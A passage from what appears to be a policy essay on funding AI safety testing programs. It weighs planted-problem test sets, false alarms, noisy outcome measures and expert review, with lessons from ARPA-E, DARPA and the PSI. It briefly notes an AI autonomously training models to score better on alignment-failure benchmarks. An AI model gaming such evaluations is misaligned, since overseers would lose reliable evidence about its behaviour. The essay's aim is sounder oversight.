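The larger set detects more planted problems, but it flags nearly every model, so its flags are almost useless to a developer. The difference between the sets matters even more if dangerous behavior is rare. If 20 of 400 models had a problem, the larger set would flag 361 models, and only 5% of those would have a problem, about the same as picking models at random. The smaller set would flag 109, of which 13% would have a problem. Most of those flags would still be false alarms, so the program also has to pay people to examine the flagged models.

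The larger set could match the smaller one's false alarm rate if each test wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of harmless models. Checking each test that thoroughly is expensive, and a manager judged by the number of tests released would have no reason to do it.

To count changed decisions, the program has each developer write down its plans before seeing the results. An outside reviewer later records whether the plan changed and whether further evidence justified the change. Delaying a harmless model because of a false alarm doesn't count.

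The timing of the spending also changes. In the first year, the program spends only $6 million, on the first set of planted problems and on five tests that two developers and a regulator have asked for. It writes the other 25 tests only if the five detect at least 10 of the 20 planted problems and flag no more than 5 of the 20 harmless models. Otherwise it spends the second year on better methods or closes. Under the first plan, it would have released about 80 tests by then without anyone knowing whether they worked.

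### Would outcome measures be too slow, noisy or easy to game?

Some outcomes take years to appear, but testing a method on planted problems can show within hours or weeks whether it works. A developer's decisions become visible at its next release. The three-year check is mainly for finding out whether these faster measures were misleading.

The National Academies' assessment of ARPA-E raises a better objection. It describes outcome measures for innovation as inherently noisy and concludes that decisions should depend less on measured performance. In the worked example, a set of tests whose true detection rate is only 40% would still meet the 50% threshold, by finding at least 10 of 20 planted problems, about a quarter of the time. With 80 planted problems, it would meet that threshold only about one time in twenty. A funder can reduce this kind of noise by paying for more planted problems.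 Noise is also a reason not to tie each team's funding to a single result, but it matters less when a funder judges a whole program on many results.

People can game an outcome test. Anthropic tested its AI auditors on the same planted model it had used to develop them, and warned that the results might be unrepresentative. It has also had Claude autonomously train models to score better on public benchmarks for alignment failures. If AI can do this cheaply, scores on public benchmarks will become weaker evidence of a program's success. The best protection is for outsiders to plant new problems for every round and keep them secret until the round is over. This costs more than reusing an old benchmark, so the second plan spends $8 million on it.

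### Can users and experts be trusted to judge?

Users sometimes misjudge what they will need. Drug companies were right that the PSI's structures were of little use to them, but many biologists started working on little-studied proteins once AlphaFold2 made accurate structures easy to get. A funder can reduce this problem by asking users what decisions they face instead of which method they want. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues conclude that agencies like DARPA and ARPA-E are best suited to mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies. Users probably know least about their future needs at that stage, so a new safety program might start with a larger reserve for broad coverage and shrink it later.

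Experts make mistakes too. The ones DARPA consulted about a new vehicle armor called the idea crazy and thought that doubling a crew's chances of surviving a roadside bomb was probably the limit. DARPA funded it anyway and reports a tenfold improvement.

Expert panels may be more likely to reject unfamiliar work than to promote their own methods, though people commonly worry about the latter. The National Academies cite a randomized experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and also to very novel ones. Reviewers' scores are still informative, since NIH grants with worse scores later produced fewer papers and citations. ARPA-E uses such scores as advice. About half of its projects would not have been funded if it had simply picked the highest scores, and these projects had not done noticeably worse, though few had finished.

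A panel's independence may matter more than which methods its members prefer. In spring 2007, representatives of the PSI Advisory Committee, which had helped steer the program, visited the centers and were "very encouraged by the progress to date". The outside panel was much harsher later that year. A safety program needs a panel that includes likely users and some skeptics. Before the panel decides, the program should give it the results of blind tests and random samples, neither of which the outside panel had in 2007.
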